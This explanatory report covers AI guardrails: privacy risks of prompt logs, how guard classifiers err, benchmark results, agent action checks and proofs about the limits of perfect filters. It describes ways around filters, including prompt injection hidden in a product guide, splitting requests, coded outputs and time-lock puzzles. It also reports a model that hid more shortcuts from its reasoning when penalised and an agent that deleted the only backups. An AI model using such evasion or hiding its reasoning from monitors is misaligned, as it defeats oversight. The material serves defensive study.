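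A log of prompts can be more sensitive than the systems it protects. An employee may paste in a password, a customer's medical complaint or a draft of the company's accounts. These normally sit in separate systems, each with its own access rules, but an inspection log gathers copies in one place, so an intruder who reaches it needn't break into those systems. The detector's labels, such as "password" or "personal data", also make the valuable entries easy to find.

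Storage is a minor cost by comparison. At 20 kilobytes per record, the shop's 1,000 daily prompts would need about seven gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. A provider with a million prompts a day would need about seven terabytes, or more if it also kept attachments. Collecting everything can still be wasteful. In May 2026, OMB withdrew the logging rules it had issued in 2021, partly because keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

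Inspection can also expose employees' private concerns to their employer. People ask chatbots about their health, their debts and how to reply to a difficult manager, and some will do so at work. An employer that reads prompts to catch leaked passwords will collect these questions too. Managers might later want to see them during a dispute, or to find out who is looking for another job. Employees who expect this may use chatbots on their own phones instead. A written rule that limits use of the log to security investigations would help, particularly if managers can't open it.

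A company can't promise that it will always delete prompts after 30 days, because a lawsuit can override its deletion schedule. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence, an obligation known as a litigation hold. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

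Incident reports create a similar risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when engineers learned of it, would help others prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may respond by writing less down, which would make the reports less useful.

Some businesses avoid part of the problem with a zero-retention contract, under which the model provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. The 2025 court order didn't cover business customers who had such an arrangement for OpenAI's API. But without records, the provider can't reconstruct an incident for its customer and will struggle to detect misuse that develops over several days. The shop could still log the prompts at its own gateway. The sensitive data would then be stored in one fewer place, but the shop would have to protect it and investigate incidents by itself.

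### Redaction, short retention and restricted access

An organisation can reduce these risks by masking sensitive text, deleting records sooner or letting fewer people read them.

| Approach | Main benefit | What remains exposed | Effect on the warranty guide investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A thief gets fewer names and passwords | Whatever the detector failed to mask | May hide which customers the assistant exposed |
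| Short retention | Old conversations can't leak | Everything recent | Works if the shop finds the breach in time |
| Restricted access | Few employees can read the text | Everything, to an insider with access or a court | Preserves the evidence, but may delay responders |

Redaction can remove evidence an investigator needs. If hidden text tells the assistant to send data to an outside email address, a filter that masks all email addresses will mask the attacker's too. Redaction also makes it harder to count victims, because 173 names become 173 identical placeholders. Replacing each name with a code that stays the same throughout the log works better. The shop could then count the people affected, and a responder with access to a separate key could identify them. Redaction depends on the same detectors as the rest of inspection, so it will miss some sensitive text.

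The minimum retention period depends on how long incidents go unnoticed. Keeping records for 30 days would have been enough for the warranty guide, which the shop discovered after 12 days, but not for a case like the false police tip, which was discovered after about two months. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping logs available for analysis for 90 to 180 days, and longer where an investigation or a law requires it. OMB requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Its rule covers security logs in general and doesn't require agencies to keep the full text of every prompt.

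Restricting access to logs keeps the most evidence. At the highest level of OMB's maturity scale, staff receive access only when they need it, and deleting old logs takes two approvals. The shop could require two people to approve opening a conversation, and log who opened it and why. It would need approvers available at night, or the restriction would delay the response to an attack.

These approaches work best in combination, because the parts of a record differ in sensitivity. The shop could keep the times, session numbers, file versions, order numbers, verdicts and actions for a year, but delete the text of prompts and responses after 30 days unless a customer complained about the conversation or a detector flagged it. In the warranty guide case, investigators could have used the year-long records alone to find the 64 conversations, the 41 that involved other people's orders, the 38 responses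 that got through and the 173 buyers. They would have needed stored text only to read the hidden instruction, which was in the guide itself, and to confirm what each response disclosed.

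## Where classification goes wrong in practice

An inspection log includes the detector's mistakes, so anyone who acts on the log needs to know where mistakes are likely. Tests from 2025 and 2026 point to several causes. Some affect every detector that reads text, and others arise when real messages differ from the detector's training data.

### The same words, different purposes

A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant how to reset a tablet without the passcode may have forgotten the passcode or stolen the tablet. The wording can be the same in both cases, so the shop needs other evidence, such as a record that this customer bought the tablet.

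Detectors can also flag harmless requests because they are worded like attacks. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to play a pirate who ignores all rules and then explain how to bake bread. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of guardrails, tested detectors on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of them, while general language models flagged 14.2% when simply asked whether the text was harmful. The paper suggests that many specialised detectors rely on surface features of attacks.

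### Vague policies

Suppose the shop's policy forbids financial advice, and a customer asks whether the extended warranty is worth the money. One employee might call the answer financial advice, and another might call it ordinary customer service. If both label training data, the detector will learn from contradictory examples.

Test sets contradict each other too. Reflection, the company behind *Iris Content Guard*, had two language models compare the labels in ten public test sets with its own policy. Both models marked about 16% of the labels as conflicting with it. If they were right, a detector that followed the policy perfectly would be marked wrong on roughly one item in six. Reflection also used a panel of language models to label its training data. The panel's labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

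How a detector treats doubtful cases can change its results considerably. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode but only 82.3% in loose mode. The team had left out borderline requests, so it considered all of these cases clear. The team also made a policy decision when it labelled the pirate-style requests as harmless. An operator that forbids every jailbreak attempt, whatever its aim, would count many of the flags on those requests as correct.

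### Evidence spread over messages and accounts

The question "Would double the dose be safe for her?" sounds alarming by itself, but an earlier message might show that the user is asking about a dog's prescription. Similarly, a harmful plan may be clear only from several messages read together.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that guard models were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, perhaps because a conversation contains more evidence.

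Results on artificial conversations can be misleading. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured the AUROC of a small version of Llama Guard 3. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.996 on conversations generated from templates, but 0.695 on a set of 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats.

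*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested guard models on harmful tasks split into smaller steps. With thresholds that flagged at most about 10% of harmless cases, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful ones and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. For prompt injections, they caught only 49% and 24%, respectively.

Attacks are even harder to detect when the evidence is spread over many accounts. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) simulated groups of agents that gather information together while each one appears to behave normally. The most sensitive method caught only 36.1% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.25%, although it could compare agents with one another. A checkpoint that judges each message separately would have less information.

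### Unfamiliar subjects, languages and formats

Programmers often talk about "injecting a dependency", a routine way of connecting parts of a program. A detector trained mainly on everyday conversation might mistake the phrase for an attack.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models on eight subjects, using rules from more than 150 real policy documents. The table shows recall for three models, with approximate false positive rates in brackets. These rates are calculated from the reported F1 scores, assuming the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

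| Guard model | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% (47%) | 66% (67%) | 29% (20%) | 76% (6%) |
| WildGuard | 77% (1%) | 64% (3%) | 50% (33%) | 86% (29%) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% (4%) | 74% (11%) | 55% (17%) | 90% (22%) |

Llama Guard 4 was useful for cybersecurity, but it flagged harmless legal examples about as often as harmful ones. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none of the finance violations and under 2% of the cybersecurity ones, probably because Microsoft built it to detect other things, such as hate and violence. A bank that installed it to stop employees from planning insider trading would have almost no protection.

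Detectors can wrongly flag harmless text that differs from the text they were tested on. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested an experimental detector that uses calculations from inside the protected model. A threshold that flagged 8.74% of artificial harmless conversations flagged 90.85% of real ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a similar problem in another detector of this type. A threshold set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts flagged a larger share of prompts from real users. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on another collection of real prompts, though not perfectly. An operator should therefore set thresholds using its own traffic.

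Even the format of a guard model's instructions can affect its accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guard models on the same prompts with seven instruction formats. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 49% to 69%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

There is less evidence on languages other than English. Young tested only English prompts, and Reflection intends Iris Content Guard only for English. Fair tests in other languages are also hard to build. When Waibl and colleagues translated prompts into less common languages, 74 translations failed a quality check even after five attempts. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers would need to label some of their messages itself to test a classifier on them.

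### Long inputs, images and audio

A long product manual might correct an earlier page with the sentence "ignore the previous instructions and use the new charger". A detector that splits the manual into short pieces could flag this sentence as a prompt injection because it checks the sentence separately from the earlier page.

Longer prompts also take longer to classify. Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard, a small prompt-injection detector, took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five datasets but 1.1 seconds on a sixth, which had long prompts. If a checkpoint has a one-second timeout and fails open, many of the longest messages could go through unchecked.

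Converting images and recordings to text adds another source of error. Software might misread one digit of a card number on a photographed receipt, and the number would then fail the check on its last digit. The accuracy figures from Young, Kang and colleagues, and Waibl and colleagues are for text, so they don't show how well a product handles photographs or speech.

### Independent tests of guard models

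Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sell guardrails, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The table shows a few of their results. GPT-OSS-120B is a general-purpose OpenAI model that they used as a detector.

| Test | System | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (1,100 harmful, 300 harmless) | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
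| | ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks (19,049 prompts, including 1,945 harmless) | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| | PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Prompt injections (2,228 prompts, including 1,766 harmless) | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2% | 2.6% |

No system was best at everything. On plain requests, the best specialised models were as accurate as the best general ones and usually faster. General models were better at detecting jailbreaks without too many false alarms, while PIGuard did best on prompt injections. The injection comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because the team asked them to look for harm rather than injections.

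*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an earlier study by members of the same research group, found that simply asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised products on the market. A year later, newer specialised models had removed that advantage for plain requests.

Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate of 0.0% on 300 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The rate may also be higher in practice, because most of the 300 test prompts were clearly harmless and the study did not use live traffic.

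Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Young suggests that some guard models may have trained on the public prompts. However, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so the two figures measure different things. Recall on the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals, gives a fairer comparison:

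| Guard model | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | about 90% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard 7B | about 84% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | about 82% | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | about 48% | 22–30% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 22% | 19–27% | 3% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set. Four of these models did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, but Llama Guard 3 did about equally badly on both. The drop shows that a high score on public prompts is a poor guide to performance on new attacks. It doesn't prove that the models had seen the public prompts in training, because Young wrote the new ones to be difficult.

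### Developers' own figures

Developers usually report better results for their own models. On Reflection's benchmark, *Iris Content Guard* caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses when each model could flag at most 5% of safe items. The next best models caught about 66% of each. But Reflection had trained its model to apply the policy that the benchmark tests. On public test sets, the best general model scored slightly higher than Reflection's after Reflection removed items whose labels conflicted with its policy.

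Reflection's comparison still shows that a classifier with a high F1 score can miss many harmful requests when false alarms are limited. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on requests as Iris Content Guard (88.5 compared with 88.8), but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to remove false alarms also removes many correct detections.

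The testing software can also change a result. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its developers' two testing programs gave different results on the same 945 responses, 6.5% of which were harmful. One program produced 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 69% to 57%.

Test prompts can also favour a particular model. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97% on a test that included prompts from another Mistral model. After the team had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. Waibl and colleagues also point out that one public ranking of 24 guardrails comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories.

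### Why agents are harder

A chatbot's words are often harmful or harmless in themselves, but the effect of a command depends on the system that runs it. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe a database agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but the folder held the only backups the company could restore its data from.

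On another server, a folder with the same name might contain temporary files, and the same command would be useful cleanup. A detector that reads only the command must classify both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them.

He and Yu propose sending each risky change to several models, along with the agent's evidence and a read-only copy of the relevant system state. The change runs only if enough of the models approve. In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level. These figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, which would probably cause more mistakes. The experiment also compares one model with several, so it doesn't show how much the copy of the system state helped.

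Pattern rules can be a poor substitute for context. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways of detecting agents that exceed their instructions. A set of pattern rules caught 86% of the violations but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. A language model caught 95.4% of the violations and flagged 5.6% of harmless behaviour. About 8% of the test cases were violations, so roughly 60% of the model's alerts were correct. If only one case in 1,000 were a violation, under 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

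### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a program that checks tool calls mainly with rules. The program rewrites disguised commands in a plainer form without running them. It then searches for 42 risky patterns, applies 170 rules, and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. It can suggest a safer command, and a session tracker looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions. Operators can have a language model check uncertain cases. If that model is unavailable, AgentTrust sends the action for review instead of allowing it.

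Yang tested the program on 300 scenarios covering files, networks, passwords and similar subjects. In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-V3 also checked everything the rules didn't block.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions allowed or only warned about | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
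| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 3,558 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The rules alone gave the most correct verdicts, but adding the language model, DeepSeek-V3, cut missed dangers from 5.4% to 0.8%. An operator whose agent can delete customer data might accept the extra false alarms and the delay. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, so a current model might well do better.

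Yang reports that AgentTrust was 96.7% accurate on another 630 scenarios, but this figure is probably too high for new situations. When the program failed because it lacked a rule, Yang added one and kept the scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges that the 630 scenarios don't test the program on unseen cases. Yang also wrote the rules and labelled the 300 main scenarios. The pattern rules in StepShield produced many false alarms, which is a reason to test AgentTrust on an organisation's own commands before relying on it.

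The session tracker made no measurable difference, because every scenario contained only one action. Its value against harm spread over several steps is therefore unknown.

Yang also notes that more rules can't help when a command's text doesn't show what data it sends. A command that uploads a stream of data to a web address may be sending a public catalogue or the whole customer database. AgentTrust allowed one such command that Yang had labelled high-risk. A language model given the same text can only infer what the data is from the surrounding conversation, without certainty.

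### Permissions and checks on actions

Yang proposes using AgentTrust alongside isolated environments, minimal access rights, human review of irreversible actions, and logs. An agent that can read only the public catalogue can't upload the customer database, even if a detector misjudges its command. The survey by Kim and colleagues supports this approach. They describe how risk grows as an agent gains access to more sensitive data, more tools and more powerful actions, and argue that defending individual components is not enough.

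Permissions do not solve the whole problem, because an agent needs some dangerous permissions to do its job. He and Yu's database agent, for example, was supposed to delete old backups. Ordinary software could check the system before each deletion and refuse to remove the last restorable backup, or it could keep deleted files for a week. The shop's refund tool could check what the customer paid and whether she has already had a refund. These safeguards don't have to interpret language, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

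### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who can study or repeatedly test a published filter can often get around it. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 guard models they tested remained vulnerable to software-optimised attacks.

Defenders can measure this weakness by testing with prompts they keep private, as Young did, or by paying people to attack the system, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. A test set loses much of its value once developers train on it. Waibl and colleagues limit access to their datasets for this reason and because some contain dangerous answers.

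Developers can reduce the weakness by undoing disguises in the text before classifying it. On Yang's 630 scenarios, AgentTrust missed 6.4% of dangerous actions with this step and 15.7% without it. Developers can also retrain a detector on the attacks that testers find, but the retrained version needs new tests.

Another approach is to flag unusual text, even if it doesn't resemble a known violation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this on types of model misbehaviour that differed from a guard model's training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the failures, and adding two measures of unusualness raised this to only 44.8%.

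### What written reasoning can hide

A model can take a reasoning step without writing it down, and a checkpoint that reads the model's reasoning can't inspect that step. Detectors also misclassify some of the reasoning they can read. *TRACE* tested 18 guard models on both prompts and reasoning, and several of them, including Llama Guard 4, missed unsafe text much more often than they flagged safe text.

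Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model was hiding more of its shortcuts.

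Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same risk applies to inspection records. If a developer used a checkpoint's verdicts on reasoning to penalise a model during training, the model might learn to leave out whatever the checkpoint flags. The number of flags would then fall even if the model's behaviour hadn't improved. To find out whether it had, the developer would have to check what the model did, for instance by comparing its tool calls and finished work with the task it was given.

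## What has been proved about the limits of guardrails

Kang and colleagues found weaknesses in all 19 guard models they tested, but that doesn't rule out one without weaknesses. Several researchers have tried to prove that a perfect guardrail is impossible. Some of their proofs are sound, but they cover narrower cases than the headlines suggest.

### An incompleteness theorem for guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced that one of its scientists, Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

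Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs. A very short program can output the letter "a" a million times, but any program that outputs a million letters typed at random almost certainly has to be long.

In the article, a checker is a guardrail that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The statement that matters is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number of bits. The proof has five steps:

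1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence at the start.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now imagine a search program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
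4. This search program is short. Only the number n changes, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits, which is 30 bits for a billion. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, even though the checker had just verified that no such program exists. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't prove the statement for any x.

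So for a large enough n, infinitely many of these statements are true, but the checker can't prove any of them. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

### From an unprovable truth to a successful attack

That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker can't prove that x has no short program, but to block x it only has to recognise that x is forbidden.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and if n is large enough, the checker can't prove the statement about program length for any of them. A simple word search still catches them all. The search program in step 3 needs a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, and a guardrail could use the same method to block them.

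A filter that blocks every prompt is another counterexample, since no forbidden prompt gets past it. It fails Vassilev's definition of alignment, which also requires the system to process acceptable prompts. But his theorem is only about forbidden prompts, so it can't show that a filter that blocks all of them must also block acceptable ones.

When a guardrail cannot prove whether a prompt is forbidden or acceptable, the outcome also depends on its default. A guardrail that blocks only what it can prove is forbidden will let the prompt through, but one that admits only what it can prove is acceptable will block it. The worst result in the second case is a false alarm, where an acceptable prompt is blocked.

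*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) restates the argument and has the same gap. It proves that for any fixed set of sound rules, there is some n beyond which the rules cannot show that an AI system's behaviour both complies with a policy and cannot be produced by a program of n bits or fewer. But the rules cannot prove the part about program length whatever the policy is, so they may still be able to prove compliance, which is all that a guardrail needs. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would work only if compliance is provable.

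Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of every guardrail in use today. His better argument is that language is ambiguous. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history or for help with an attack. This ambiguity is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they are unavoidable.

### Finite context windows

A real model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With a window of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are roughly 10^5,000,000 possible prompts. That number is finite, so in principle a table could list every prompt with the correct verdict. A guardrail that used this table would never make a mistake.

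Nobody could build the table, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Vassilev similarly argues that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt that fits in the context window. This practical argument is strong and doesn't depend on Gödel.

He also offers a version of his theorem for finite windows, but its proof has two further problems. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. He counts this case as a success because the checker can't prove the statement, but the theorem was supposed to produce a true statement that the checker can't prove.

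The other case requires the search program, which includes the checker, to be shorter than n bits. A million tokens of text is about 32 million bits, while a guard model with eight billion parameters takes up about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. A program that prints a prompt would be far shorter than the guard model, so the statement would be false for every prompt in the window, and the contradiction in step 5 never arises.

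### Which policies a perfect guard can enforce

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

A policy is decidable if some program can correctly determine, for any text, whether the text violates the policy. The program can run for as long as necessary, but it must always finish.

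If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that an exact guard exists and we want to decide whether a text w is forbidden. The guard reads a prompt together with an output, so we first need a prompt that leads to w. We can find one by running the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices until it produces w. This search always ends because the model can produce any text. The guard's verdict on that prompt and w is then the answer, so the policy is decidable.

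If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only 500, adding a list of 500 corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that catches every forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and one that never blocks a permitted output must miss infinitely many forbidden ones.

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search any text for them. Policies about what a program does are often undecidable. Suppose the shop forbids any script that would delete its customer database. Someone submits a script that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and deletes the database if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The script is harmless only if there is no such number, which is Goldbach's conjecture. A perfect guard would have to determine whether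 the conjecture is true, and do the same for any other question that someone could build into a script.

No guard program can block every script that would delete a database and allow every script that would not. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program will ever finish. Someone could write a script that runs the program in isolation and then deletes the database. The guard would block the script if the program finishes and allow it if the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

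| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search the text |
| Scripts that delete the database within their first million steps | Yes | A program can run the script in isolation for a million steps |
| Scripts that ever delete the database | No | A decision would reveal whether any given program finishes |
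| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes | A known method settles all of them |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's theorem |
| Any fixed set of texts, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes | A finite table can list them |

The last row covers every model with a limit on the length of its responses, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to those models. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable policy, no general method can construct the exact guard for every length limit. If one could, anyone could decide whether a text is forbidden by building the guard for texts of that length. This argument doesn't show that an exact guard for a particular product would be hard or impossible to build.

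They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can read the code of any guard it is given and always determine correctly whether that guard catches them all. So no universal test for buyers can exist, though a developer may still be able to prove that a particular guard catches every forbidden text.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A guard checks a script before it runs. Amer and colleagues compare such a guard with a monitor, which tracks a program's actions as it runs and can stop each one before it happens.

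If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, an exact monitor only has to stop the program whenever its next action is on the list. The script that tests Goldbach's conjecture could run for years, and the monitor would stop it only if it tried to delete the database, so the monitor never has to predict whether that will happen.

This works only if the monitor can see and stop every action. In the tests by Toyoda and colleagues, no single control checked all 15 actions. Somebody also has to choose the right actions for the list, which can be hard because an agent such as He and Yu's may have to delete files to do its job.

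A monitor has no such advantage when the harm is in the text itself. If an agent is about to send an email, the monitor has to decide whether the contents are forbidden, which is the same problem a guard has.

### Coded answers and divided requests

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already used Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to show that no filter can correctly judge what every program does. Their second result covers outputs of limited length.

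A user can tell a model to write its answer in a code. A filter that checks only the output has no access to the code the user chose, so any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one. For example, "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" might be a step in a recipe for explosives. If the policy also forbids coded versions of forbidden text, the filter must either block every output or allow every output.

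The proof assumes that the model can encode text in any way the user describes and that the user may be able to decode it. This is consistent with the existence of a perfect lookup table, which requires a fixed set of forbidden texts. In the proof, the set isn't fixed, because the same sentence may be harmless for one user and forbidden for another, depending on what each can decode.

In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". In each new conversation, the user asks for one bit of a forbidden text, and the model answers "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. The impossibility result doesn't cover checks on the user's prompts, which might reject such instructions.

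An attacker can also divide a request into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The attacker separately asks for three things that a filter might reasonably allow: an email inviting the reader to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file.

This attack works only if the attacker knows how to put the parts together. For example, a model that outputs every letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone write a dangerous recipe unless they already know the recipe. The team concludes that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring instead of relying on better classifiers.

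### Filters that run faster than the model

Even if a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run much faster than the model they protect, as most guard models do.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n, along with a number r. The solution is

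r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. If t is a billion, that takes a billion steps. The creator can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then needs only a few thousand steps for primes of a typical size.

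An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as a string of random digits. Text generators use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker gives one this string in place of those numbers. The generator then produces an ordinary-looking prompt, perhaps a question about a late parcel.

The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a real question about a parcel.

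The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message. It also depends on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, and the shop's model presumably doesn't share it. Their result rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but a fast filter could still protect a particular one.

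A similar proof covers filters on a model's output, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that proof, the harm becomes apparent only after the recipient does far more computation than the filter can.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, concludes that filtering requires about as much computation as the model itself and access to the model's internals. The theorems show this only for the worst case. The result for outside filters also doesn't apply to Anthropic's probes, which read the protected model's activations. If a model decrypted a hidden request, a probe might be able to detect it.

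### Error rates in ordinary use

None of these proofs shows how often a guardrail makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that a guardrail can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list covers all but one in a million of the model's outputs. A guard could pass the permitted outputs on that list and block everything else. It would never miss a violation and would wrongly block less than one output in a million, even if the policy were undecidable. However, no general method can correctly sort every such list into permitted and forbidden outputs.

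A low average error rate also doesn't protect against attackers, who look for the rare errors. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause at least λ in damage per success, the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $100,000. The expected loss is at least 10 cents per use, or $100,000 a day for a provider with a million uses a day.

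### Planning for mistakes

NIST recommends that red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating their guardrails against those prompts, and that organisations be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These measures are meant to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Prompts that got past a guardrail may fail once it is updated, and Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find replacements.

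This advice is good despite a gap in the proof, because nobody knows how to build a perfect guardrail for a general chatbot. The announcement's title refers to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model, but none of the three measures specifically requires an organisation to inspect live prompts.

Amer and colleagues focus on how organisations write their policies. If a rule depends on what a text means or what effect it has, they recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead of requiring zero violations. The policy should specify the kind of use and attacker the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. They also caution that blocking more isn't always safer, because a blocked response might have contained a warning somebody needed.

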